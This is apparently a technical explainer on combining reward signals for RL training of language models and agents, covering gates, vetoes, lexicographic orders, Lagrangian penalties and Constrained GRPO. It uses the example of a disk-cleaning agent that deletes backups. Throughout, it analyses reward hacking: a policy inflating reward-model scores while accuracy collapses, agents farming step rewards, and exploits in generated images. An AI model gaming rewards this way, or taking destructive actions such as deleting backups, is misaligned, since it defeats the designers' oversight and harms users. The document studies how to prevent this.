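Even with perfect normalisation, some compromises never get the highest weighted sum. Suppose the designer scores each rollout for thoroughness and caution, and there are three policies. The bold policy always scores (1, 0), the balanced policy (0.4, 0.4) and the timid policy (0, 1). If thoroughness has weight w and caution 1 − w, their rewards are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no value of w gives the balanced policy the highest reward.

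This matters less if the agent can choose between policies at random. An agent that is bold in half of its rollouts and timid in the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both scores. Random mixing can produce any average between those of two policies, so every efficient compromise between the average scores has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. A designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing if fixed weights never select the balanced policy.

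But training may not find the even mixture. As with the reckless and cautious ways of freeing the disk, every mixture earns the same reward at one weight (here w = 0.5), and one of the extremes earns the most at any other weight. The even mixture would also leave half of the customers with no caution at all.

Chebyshev scalarisation, also spelled Tchebycheff, scores a rollout by its worst shortfall. If zₖ* is the ideal value of score k, the aim is to minimise

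maxₖ wₖ(zₖ* − rₖ).

With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights of 1, the bold and timid policies each have a worst shortfall of 1, and the balanced policy has one of 0.6, so the balanced policy now scores best. This result depends on scoring each rollout separately, as GRPO does. If the designer applied the formula to averages over many rollouts, the even mixture would score best, with a shortfall of 0.5.

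When every score is 0 or 1, the method becomes all-or-nothing. If the disk agent is scored on v and on safety (1 − c), only rollout 2 has no shortfall. The rollout that deleted the backups and the rollouts that failed safely all have a shortfall of 1. Doubling the weight of safety ranks the rollout that deleted the backups last, but a rollout that deletes the backups and fails to free the disk then scores the same as one that deletes them and succeeds.

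The maximum also ignores progress on every score except the worst one. A smooth version replaces it with

g = μ · ln Σₖ exp( wₖ(zₖ* − rₖ) / μ ),

where a small μ brings the result close to the maximum and a larger μ gives the other scores more influence. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, used this form to train a filter that removes risky tools before an agent can choose them. The filter can make two kinds of error, leaving in an unsafe tool or removing a safe one. If both have weight 1 and μ is 1, one error of each kind gives g = 1.69 and two errors of the same kind give 2.13, whereas a plain sum would be 2 in both cases. A further formula turns g into a reward between 0 and 1.

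Wang and colleagues tested the filter on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. On harmless requests, agents protected by the filter scored 0.69 when it was trained with the smooth reward and 0.59 when it was trained with an all-or-nothing reward for choosing the right tools. On harmful requests, where lower is better, they scored 0.19 in both cases. But the smooth reward also gives partial credit, so the comparison can't show whether Chebyshev scalarisation is better than a weighted sum with partial credit.

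### Fitting weights to a desired ranking

A designer may find it easier to say which rollouts are better than to choose weights. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published an early method for fitting weights to such rankings, called rule-based rewards, for chatbots that must refuse some requests. A language model checks whether simple statements about a response are true, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. The reward is an ordinary reward model's score plus a weighted sum of the results. To find the weights, the researchers wrote rules for ranking kinds of responses, generated examples and fitted the weights to that ranking.

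For each pair of examples, the fitting procedure minimises

max( 0, 1 − (R(better) − R(worse)) ).

This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, and it grows as the lead shrinks or turns negative. The weights therefore depend on the whole desired ranking and on the scale of the reward model's scores, which they have to outweigh.

The same approach works for the disk example. Suppose the designer wants to rank safe success first, then the good plan that ran out of steps, then giving up, then deletion, with each reward at least 0.5 above the next. If task success has weight 1, the plan weight must be at least 0.71 to separate the good plan from giving up. With that plan weight, λ must be at least 2.07 to put deletion 0.5 below giving up. At these minimum values, the rewards for rollouts 1 to 4 are −0.43 (deletion), 1.36 (safe success), 0.57 (good plan) and 0.07 (giving up).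 Training discourages both deletion and giving up because their rewards are below the mean of 0.39.

Weights fitted to four rollouts may misrank behaviour those rollouts don't include, such as a partial deletion or a plan that asks the user for permission, and a policy in training keeps producing new behaviour. The ranking also doesn't determine the effective weights, which still change from group to group under GRPO.

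A weighted sum cannot produce some rankings. A designer might want a better plan to raise the reward of a safe rollout and lower the reward of a destructive one, since a carefully planned deletion is worse than a clumsy accident. This would require a positive weight on plan quality, q, for safe rollouts and a negative weight for destructive ones, but a weighted sum applies the same weight to both.

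## Gates and priority orders among the signals

Instead of applying one weighted sum to every rollout, a designer can let the formula depend on what the agent did. A gate gives one reward only if the rollout meets another condition, so an agent might get credit for its plan only if it also freed the disk. A veto cancels a reward when the rollout breaks a rule. A lexicographic order ranks the signals by importance and uses a less important signal only to compare rollouts that tie on the more important ones. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

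### A safety-first rule for the disk example

A designer could put safety first, task success second and plan quality last:

R = −1 if c = 1, and R = v + 0.2(q − 0.5) otherwise.

| Rollout | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: deleted backups | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| 2: safe success | 1.00 | +1.42 |
| 3: ran out of steps | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| 4: gave up | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Because q runs from 0 to 1, the plan term lies between −0.1 and +0.1. Safe successes earn 0.9 to 1.1 and safe failures earn −0.1 to 0.1, so even a perfect plan can't raise a failure's reward above a success's. The two ranges don't overlap as long as the weight on q is below 1. A learned score without a fixed range can break this ordering. If a reward model scores one plan 5 and another 30, a weight of 0.2 makes their rewards differ by 5 points, five times the reward for freeing the disk.

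A weighted sum with a suitable penalty can rank these four rollouts in the same order. Under the gate, however, neither task success nor a better plan can raise the reward of a rollout that deleted backups. The designer could also subtract plan quality from the reward of those rollouts, which would produce the ranking that a weighted sum can't express.

The rule puts safety first when it compares finished rollouts, but not when the agent must choose under risk. The earlier gamble on an uninspected folder earns about 1 − 2p on average, where p is the risk of deleting backups. Training that maximises average reward therefore favours the gamble over giving up whenever p is below about 50%. Replacing the reward of −1 with −99 lowers this threshold to about 1%, but in GRPO such a low reward shrinks the differences between the other rollouts' advantages, just as a large penalty does.

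### Cancelling a reward

*CARE* (2026) scores responses against written criteria and implements a veto by multiplying the ordinary reward by 1 for each anti-hacking criterion the response meets and by 0 for each one it violates. A single violation therefore makes the whole reward zero.

A reward of zero deters violations only if other rollouts earn clearly more. Multiplying v + 0.5q by 1 − c gives the disk rollouts rewards of 0, 1.25, 0.40 and 0.05. The rollout that deletes the backups then gets an advantage of −0.85 and the one that gives up gets −0.75, so training discourages the two almost equally. If rewards can be negative, multiplying by zero can even raise a violating rollout's reward, for example from −0.08 to 0.

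*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem by cancelling only positive preference scores. When a detector finds a known exploit in an image, a positive score becomes zero and a negative score stays unchanged. Images without exploits get no bonus, since a bonus would give the model another target to game.

*SafeSearch* (2025) applies a stricter rule, giving a search agent a fixed negative score for an unsafe answer to a safety-related request and a helpfulness score for a safe one. Scoring only the final answer did not sufficiently discourage unsafe search queries, so the method also rewards or penalises each query.

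A veto can also apply to only part of a reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge model gives one verdict for each dimension of an answer. A dimension counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Extra material can't make up for that failure within the dimension, but good results on other dimensions can, because the method adds the dimensions together.

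### How HERO orders a checker and a reward model

HERO, the training method from Tao and colleagues, gives a checker priority over a reward model. For each maths problem, the trainer samples a group of answers and calculates their rewards in four steps:

1. The checker marks each answer right or wrong, which divides the group into two classes.
2. Within each class, the trainer rescales the reward-model scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result u.
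3. A wrong answer earns α(2u − 1), and a right one earns 1 + β(2u − 1).
4. The trainer multiplies the rewards by a weight that depends on how much the reward-model scores vary within the group.

With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems that are easy to verify, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can change the order among right answers or among wrong ones, but it can't put a wrong answer above a right one.

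When only one answer is right, the rescaling gives it 0.95, the bottom of its band, however good it is. Its score is both the lowest and the highest in its class, so u is 0, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. When two answers are right, the rescaling stretches even a tiny difference between their scores, which may be noise, to the full width of the band. Scores of 7.00 and 7.01 become 0.95 and 1.05, just as scores of 2 and 12 would.

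A narrow band limits the reward model's influence only in groups with both right and wrong answers, where these distortions are small compared with the gap between the bands. When the checker marks every answer wrong, all the rewards lie in one band, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the band's width. The reward model then determines the whole update, whether α is 0.05 or 0.5.

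The weight in the fourth step is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's reward-model scores and σ̄ is a running average of σ. The idea is that a wide spread of scores marks a problem from which the model can learn more. With the values in the paper's main text (w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2, k = 5), a group with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix gives different values (0.4, 3 and 6).

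As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, and GRPO's division cancels this weight too. The weight can affect training only if the trainer omits the division or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. The paper's heading for this step refers to reweighting advantages, which suggests the latter.

A lexicographic order can have more than two levels. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks answers by correctness, then by length, and then by reward-model score. It groups lengths into bins because exact lengths would rarely tie, so the reward-model score would almost never affect the ranking. With bins of 500 tokens, for example, the reward-model score determines the order of two correct answers of 620 and 900 tokens, but both rank above a correct answer of 1,100 tokens.

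### HERO's results in mathematics

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easy-to-verify problems, 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. They compared HERO with the checker alone and with AceMath-7B-RM alone. The table shows average accuracy on four easy-to-verify test sets and two hard-to-verify ones. GPT-4o judged whether each answer on the hard-to-verify sets matched the reference.

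| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to verify | Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to verify | Checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
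| Mixed | Checker | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO had the best average in every comparison, but its lead was smallest after training on hard-to-verify problems, where a reward model should help most. This may be because the checker rejects every answer to many of these problems, so the training signal comes only from the reward model. Training on such problems with the reward model alone raised the average reward-model score from under 5 to over 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard test set fell from about 75% to almost zero.

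A second model, OctoThinker-8B, showed the opposite pattern, so this explanation may not hold in general. HERO's lead over the better of the two single rewards was largest after training on hard-to-verify problems, at 5.6 points on the easy-to-verify tests and 3.7 on the others. It was smallest after training on easy-to-verify problems, at 2.0 and 2.3 points. In all the tests, the model wrote one answer to a math problem without using tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

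An appendix compares HERO with naive blending, a weighted average of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, accuracy on the easy-to-verify tests was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, which is no clear improvement over the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify sets, blending reached at most 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO. Scale may explain part of the failure. If the blend used raw reward-model scores, a score of 30 with a weight of 0.1 would still outweigh a correct answer. The experiment did not include a blend that normalises each signal separately, which would be a stronger competitor.

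Grading wrong answers mattered more than grading right ones. When HERO graded only the wrong answers and gave all the right ones the same reward, accuracy was 61.4% on the easy-to-verify tests and 68.4% on the hard-to-verify evaluation. The comparison figures, apparently for grading only the right answers, were 59.4% and 62.2%.

One explanation is that the reward model gives credit to correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker rejects all eight answers in a group but one is actually good, the reward model can still rank that answer first and give it a positive advantage. It can't do this in a group with mixed verdicts, because a rejected answer earns at most 0.05. A more accurate checker should therefore provide some of the same benefit. With a seven-billion-parameter language model as the checker, accuracy on the hard-to-verify tests rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, more than half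 of HERO's gain.

Tao and colleagues also found that the reward model ranks an accepted answer above a rejected one 79% of the time on average, though in about one group in seven it did little better or worse than chance. But HERO uses the reward model only to rank answers within each of those two classes, a harder task that this measurement doesn't cover. A reward model about ten times as large brought no clear improvement, with scores of 62.8% on the easy-to-verify tests and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

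### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

*GDPO* used a gate to stop the model from pursuing an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. In the original maths experiments, an answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. In the gated version, only correct answers could earn the length reward, so a wrong answer earned 0, a long correct answer earned 1 and a short correct answer earned 2.

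The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the AIME competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate made the model more accurate than it was before training. It also allowed more overlong answers, as should be expected when correctness comes first. On the other four problem sets, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Adding it to GRPO lowered accuracy on three of them and made no difference on the fourth. The gate's benefit therefore depended on how the trainer normalised the rewards.

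The gate also changes which groups affect training. When every answer in a group is wrong, the ordinary length reward still gives shorter answers a higher reward. With the gate, all the rewards in that group are zero, so the group does not change the model.

HERO instead adds reward differences among failures and benefits from them. The two results are compatible because the second signals differ. The length of a wrong answer is a poor indicator of how close it came to being right, whereas a reward model's score may be a useful one. For the disk agent, a gate on task success would suit a bonus for using few commands, but it would erase the difference in reward between an agent that ran out of steps on a good plan and one that gave up.

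*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate for software agents. The agent collects rewards for single steps only if its long-term reward reaches a set threshold. This removes the incentive to collect step rewards by, for example, repeating harmless commands in a rollout that achieves nothing.

### Forcing violations below the group mean

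A veto in GRPO discourages a violation only if the resulting reward lies below the group mean. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate a penalty that guarantees this. They trained models for creative writing, using a reward model to score text quality and a language model to check constraints such as word limits.

Suppose k of n responses violate a constraint, and m is the highest reward among those k. The trainer subtracts the same penalty δ from each violator. The best violator then has m − δ, and the group mean falls to (Σr − kδ)/n, where Σr is the sum of the original rewards. For the best violator to lie at least γ below the new mean, the penalty must satisfy

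δ ≥ (n·m + n·γ − Σr) / (n − k).

In the paper's example, three responses earn 8, 8 and 3, the second violates a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The violating response gets a negative advantage but still ranks above the compliant response that earned 3. RLMR therefore controls the sign of a violating response's advantage but does not impose a lexicographic order.

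With rewards of v + 0.5q and the paper's usual setting of γ = 0.5, the method gives the disk group a penalty of 1.55. This lies between 1.40 and 2.95, the range in which a fixed penalty ranks the deletion last and still discourages giving up. The advantages are −0.96 for deleting the backups, +1.62 for the safe success, 0 for the good plan and −0.67 for giving up. The trainer recalculates the penalty for each group, so the designer doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

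The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
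| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

RLMR beat the equal-weight average on all three measures. Some of its lead in writing quality came from a filter that discards uninformative groups, including those in which every response violates a constraint. Liao and colleagues tried only one set of fixed weights, so a better-tuned sum might have come closer. RLMR also beat the average on most measures for three other models, although it scored lower on ComplexBench for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model (52.35% against 53.91%).

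### Writing the conditions before training

Gates need conditions that a program or judge can apply consistently. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) set these conditions before training starts. For each prompt, language models produce a weighted list of criteria and, where possible, small programs that check explicit constraints such as length or required words. The same specification applies to every response to that prompt, so a judge doesn't invent new standards for each one.

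Weng and colleagues average the results instead of using them as gates. If s_r is the score on the criteria, s_c the share of programs that accept the response and s_g an overall grade from a language model, the reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α).

With α = 1, a response that meets both of its hard constraints and scores 0.6 on the other two measures earns 0.73. A response that breaks one of the constraints but scores 0.9 on the other measures earns 0.77. Better writing can therefore outweigh breaking a constraint that the specification calls hard, and the paper acknowledges that its fixed rule doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the signals.

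The programs still helped. In a controlled comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model, training with the two judged scores raised the average score on three benchmarks from 40.3 to 47.8, and training with the programs added raised it to 49.9. The experiment did not test whether using the programs as vetoes would work better. The method's own programs check only surface features of text, but for an agent, a specification could list the files that must not be deleted during each task, and a program could veto any rollout that deleted one.

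### When the condition is wrong

A gate's reliability depends on the condition that controls it. HERO relies entirely on the checker, so it would give the four disk rollouts rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. The deletion ranks first because it passed the disk check with the best plan. The safety-first rule prevents this only if the detector flags the missing backups. If it doesn't, rollout 1 earns 1.08, the highest reward in the group.

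False alarms can also teach the agent to give up. If the detector wrongly flags the safe success as well as the real deletion, both earn −1 and giving up gets an advantage of +0.85. A weighted sum with a small penalty reduces this problem because success can outweigh a false alarm, but success can then also outweigh a real violation. A strict gate therefore makes most sense for conditions that a program can check accurately, such as whether a particular file still exists, and less sense for a judge model's opinion of whether a plan was reckless.

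### When every rollout fails the condition

If all four disk rollouts delete the backups, all of them earn −1 and the policy learns nothing. This is better than a weighted sum, which would reward the most effective deletion. But a policy that nearly always breaks the rule will learn slowly. If it breaks it in 90% of rollouts, about 43% of groups of eight contain no safe rollout.

For a gate on task success, empty groups are a drawback without that compensation, because an agent most needs guidance on difficult tasks. Training on good examples before reinforcement learning reduces the problem. Verma recommends this order in *What Broke & Why*, since there is nothing to grade in reinforcement learning until the agent can produce valid attempts.

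A simple gate also treats near misses and gross failures alike, so an agent that deletes one backup gets the same −1 as an agent that deletes a hundred. Liao and colleagues defend all-or-nothing checks for creative writing because they consider a text that meets only some of its constraints as useless as one that meets none, and because they want to stop the model from trading one constraint against another. The first argument doesn't apply to the server, where losing one backup is much less serious than losing all of them.

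A designer can grade violations and still keep the priority order by giving each class of rollout its own band of rewards. If s is the share of backups that the agent deleted, a reward of −1 − 0.1s places every unsafe rollout between −1.1 and −1, below every safe one. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses such bands to train models that plan robot tasks. A plan that violates a safety rule scores below one that attempts an impossible action, which scores below one that only misses the goal. Within a band, the reward rises with progress. The method measures progress against a reference plan, because a model could otherwise inflate its share of completed steps by writing shorter plans.

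*SiLR* (2026) provides some evidence that grading violations by their extent helps tool-using agents. It compared three rewards, based on how far the agent's actions violated the constraints, how many constraints they violated, and whether they violated any. A gate blocked inadmissible actions during training but not during evaluation. Only the agent trained on the extent of the violations did better than the untrained model. The count gave little guidance because it stayed the same over 98% of the range of possible actions.

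Grading violations by severity moves the agent towards less harm, but in GRPO it can also reinforce behaviour that the rule forbids. If all four rollouts in a group delete backups, the one that deletes the fewest gets a positive advantage, and training makes all its actions more likely, including the deletions.

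## Penalties that adjust to a violation limit

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess λ. In the disk example, only values between 1.40 and 2.95 rank the deletion last and still discourage giving up, and this range changes as the agent learns. A violation limit, such as "at most 1% of rollouts may delete a backup", is easier to choose because it has a direct meaning. In the Lagrangian method, the designer sets the limit and the training procedure searches for a λ that meets it.

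### Raising the penalty until violations fall

Let J_R be the policy's average reward, J_C its average safety cost and d the limit. The method replaces the constraint J_C ≤ d with a penalty on the excess:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

The trainer looks for the policy that maximises L and the λ that minimises it. If violations exceed the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, while a smaller λ lowers L if violations are below the limit. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every rollout, so maximising L is ordinary training with the reward R − λc, and the limit affects the policy only through λ.

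In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. After each policy update, it measures the violation rate ĉ in the latest rollouts and sets

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(ĉ − d) ),

where η is the step size.

Suppose λ starts at 0, the disk agent deletes backups in 25% of rollouts, the limit is 1% and η is 0.5. While the violation rate stays at 25%, λ grows by 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.12 per update. The table shows when λ passes the thresholds for the four example rollouts under the reward v + 0.5q − λc.

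| Update | λ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | Deletion earns less than the safe success |
| 8 | 0.96 | Deletion falls below the group mean (threshold 0.88) |
| 9 | 1.08 | Deletion earns less than the good plan that ran out of steps |
| 12 | 1.44 | Deletion earns less than giving up |
| 25 | 3.00 | Giving up rises above the group mean |

Training therefore reinforces the deletion until the eighth update of λ. After that, violations should become rarer and λ should grow more slowly, so it may never reach 3.00. If violations stop, λ falls by only 0.005 per update, so it takes 24 updates without violations to cancel the increase from one update with a 25% violation rate. The average violation rate over those 25 updates is 1%.

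Adding up the rule over T updates gives a general bound:

average of ĉ ≤ d + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT).

If λ stops growing, the average violation rate over the whole training run approaches the limit or falls below it. But the final policy may still exceed the limit, because the average also includes all the earlier policies.

### What strong duality guarantees

The earlier choice between a reckless way of freeing the disk (always succeeds, always deletes backups) and a cautious one (succeeds in 60% of rollouts, never deletes them) shows why the method can find the right answer. For a given λ, the highest value of L is

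g(λ) = max( 1 − λ, 0.6 ) + 0.01λ.

The function g is lowest at λ = 0.4, where it equals 0.604. The best policy under a 1% limit also succeeds in 60.4% of rollouts, so the best reward within the limit equals the lowest value of g. This equality is called strong duality.

The usual guarantee depends on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with costs strictly below every limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this condition the constrained problem is equivalent to a game between a policy and multipliers chosen from a bounded set, provided the set contains an optimal multiplier. The condition fails when a limit is zero, because no policy can have a negative violation rate. Duality may still hold in that case, but λ can never fall because ĉ − d is never negative.

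Duality also requires policies that can mix methods at random. If the disk agent had to use the same method every time, its best permitted success rate would be 60%, while the minimum of g would still be 60.4%, leaving a gap of 0.4 percentage points. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning when every randomised policy is available. A language model can't represent every policy, so a gap may remain.

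Even without a gap, training may not find the solution. Liu and colleagues point out that the problem is generally not convex in the policy's parameters. Their proof for alternating updates guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. The proof also requires an objective that curves as the multiplier λ changes, but the ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ.

### Why λ oscillates or lags

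Suppose the trainer could find the best policy for every λ immediately. Starting from λ = 0, the agent is reckless and λ jumps by 0.495. λ is now above 0.4, so the agent becomes cautious and λ drifts down by 0.005 per update. Once λ falls below 0.4, the agent is reckless again and λ jumps to 0.89. From then on, the agent is reckless in one update out of every 100. The average violation rate is exactly 1%, but each policy either always deletes backups or never does, and the developer might deploy one that always does.

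Real policies change gradually, which makes the jumps less abrupt but adds a delay. By the time the violation rate has fallen to the limit, λ may be much higher than necessary. A smaller step reduces this overshoot but slows the response. With η = 0.05 in the disk example, λ would need 74 updates instead of eight to pass 0.88.

Measurement noise makes the problem worse. If the true violation rate is 1% and each batch has 64 rollouts, about 53% of batches contain no violations, and a single violation gives a measured rate of 1.6%. Averaging over several batches reduces the noise but further delays the penalty's adjustment.

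Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering in 2020. The ordinary rule sets the penalty from accumulated past errors. They added terms for the current error and its trend, so the penalty reacts before the accumulated error has grown. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates that anticipate the next change and proves convergence for the final policy, not just for an average.

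*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports an experiment on a control task that shows both oscillation and saturation. A GRPO variant satisfied the constraint at a sustained rate of 75.4%, averaged over four training runs, with visible oscillation. The rate for PPO with an adaptive multiplier was 27.4%. In all four GRPO runs, one of the two adaptive penalty weights reached its maximum after about 200 of 800 updates and stayed there, so it acted as a fixed penalty for most of training.

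### Limits on learned scores

Josef Dai and colleagues brought the method to chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness, then maximised the reward subject to a limit on the average cost. They estimated the average cost with a moving average.

Two details of the procedure keep λ manageable. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later paper that uses the method, the trainer divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, helpfulness then has a weight of 0.1 and harmfulness 0.9, so a large multiplier does not make the whole update larger. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update rule as

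ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · J_C,

where α is a step size and J_C here stands for the cost relative to the limit. This keeps λ positive, but a small λ grows very slowly. With α · J_C = 0.024, λ rises by 2.4% per update at λ = 1 and by only 0.24% at λ = 0.1.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the procedure lowered the costs that a learned cost model assigned to responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. The same cost model was apparently used in training, so the result shows that the optimisation worked but is weaker evidence that people would have found the responses less harmful.

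Ted Moskovitz and colleagues, also in 2023, limited each learned score in a combined reward to prevent over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the point beyond which a higher score no longer means better responses. The researcher trains a policy to maximise the score and plots the results against a more trusted evaluation. The researcher then trains a second policy to reach the score at which the trusted evaluation peaked, while keeping it as close as possible to the original model. The disk agent, for example, might be trained to reach a plan-quality score of 0.7, with no incentive to go higher. The method requires a trusted evaluation, and the peak may move when the tasks change.

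Safe RLHF requires three trained models: one for reward, one for cost and the policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, need only two. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of responses without training a reward model. First, they train a helpful model π_h on helpfulness pairs. They then train the final policy π on pairs in which annotators marked the more harmful response. If π is the best policy for the reward r − λc with a KL penalty of strength β, the difference in cost between two responses is

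c(y₁) − c(y₂) = (β/λ) · [ log( π_h(y₁)/π(y₁) ) − log( π_h(y₂)/π(y₂) ) ].

A response therefore counts as costly to the extent that π is less likely than π_h to write it. The procedure adjusts π until these implied costs fit the annotators' labels, then repeats this for successive values of λ. Du and colleagues report that it performs better than SACPO, an earlier method with two models, and about as well as a variant of SACPO. For an agent, this approach would need labelled pairs of complete rollouts.

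### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to GRPO. Each cost is 1 if a rollout breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of rollouts that break it. A designer can then set the limit as a percentage, without interpreting the scale of a learned cost model.

The method also normalises the multipliers. The trainer keeps one adjustable number bₖ for each rule and another, b_R, for the reward, and computes

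λₖ = exp(bₖ) / ( exp(b_R) + Σⱼ exp(bⱼ) ).

The reward gets the remaining weight, λ_R = 1 − Σₖ λₖ. With a single constraint, a cost weight of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the reward, the same ratio as an ordinary penalty of λ = 9. A weight of 0.99 corresponds to λ = 99. A constraint can dominate the training signal while all the weights stay between 0 and 1.

The paper's main concern is whether to mix the signals before or after normalising them within the group. Suppose the trainer mixes first, into S = λ_R R − Σₖ λₖCₖ, and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ_S. Let g be the resulting policy update and Nₖ the direction that would make violations of rule k more likely. If the multipliers could vary independently, a small increase in λₖ would change the update by

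∂g/∂λₖ = −Nₖ/σ_S + g · Cov(S, Cₖ)/σ_S².

The first term pushes harder against violations, as intended. The second rescales the group's whole update, including the part that rewards task success. Rollouts that break the rule usually have a lower S, so the covariance is negative and the update shrinks. In the disk group, raising λ from 0.5 to 10 reduces the effective weight of task success from 1.07 to 0.13.

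All the terms in a group share the same divisor, so within one group it is not quite right to describe this as a change in the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints, as Girgis and colleagues do. The distortion appears when the trainer adds up several groups. A group without violations keeps its full task reward however large λ becomes, while a group with violations loses most of it. Likewise, if only the reward varies within a group, its weight cancels, so the reward keeps its full influence there even when λ_R is almost zero.

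Constrained GRPO therefore normalises each signal separately and mixes afterwards:

A = λ_R z_R − Σₖ λₖzₖ,

where each z is a normalised score. A small λ_R now has a small effect in every group. The paper acknowledges that this no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. But the multiplier update still uses the raw violation rate, so λ can settle at a positive value only when the measured rate equals the limit.

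As with fixed weights, λ has no effect on a group in which every rollout breaks the rule. Few groups carry any safety signal when the violation rate is near the limit. At a rate of 1%, for example, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no violation.

### Gridworld, driving and maths experiments

The first experiment used a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava, which covered 20% of the squares, or letting its battery fall below 10%. The limit was 1% for each kind of violation, and training ran for 512,000 episodes with five random seeds.

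With separate normalisation, violation rates rose towards the limit and the agent reached the goal more reliably. With mixing before normalisation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. In a further test with fixed weights, mixing first almost eliminated lava steps even at a lava weight of 0.01. The paper counts violation rates at the limit as a success. That is right if the designer really accepts violations up to the limit, but a designer who wrote 1% as a rough stand-in for "never" might prefer the overcautious result.

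The second experiment trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving. Its main reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. Three constraints required the car to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of scenes. The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation. In the synthetic test scenes, the car starts from a disturbed position or heading.

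| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, normalising first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
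| Constrained GRPO, mixing first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

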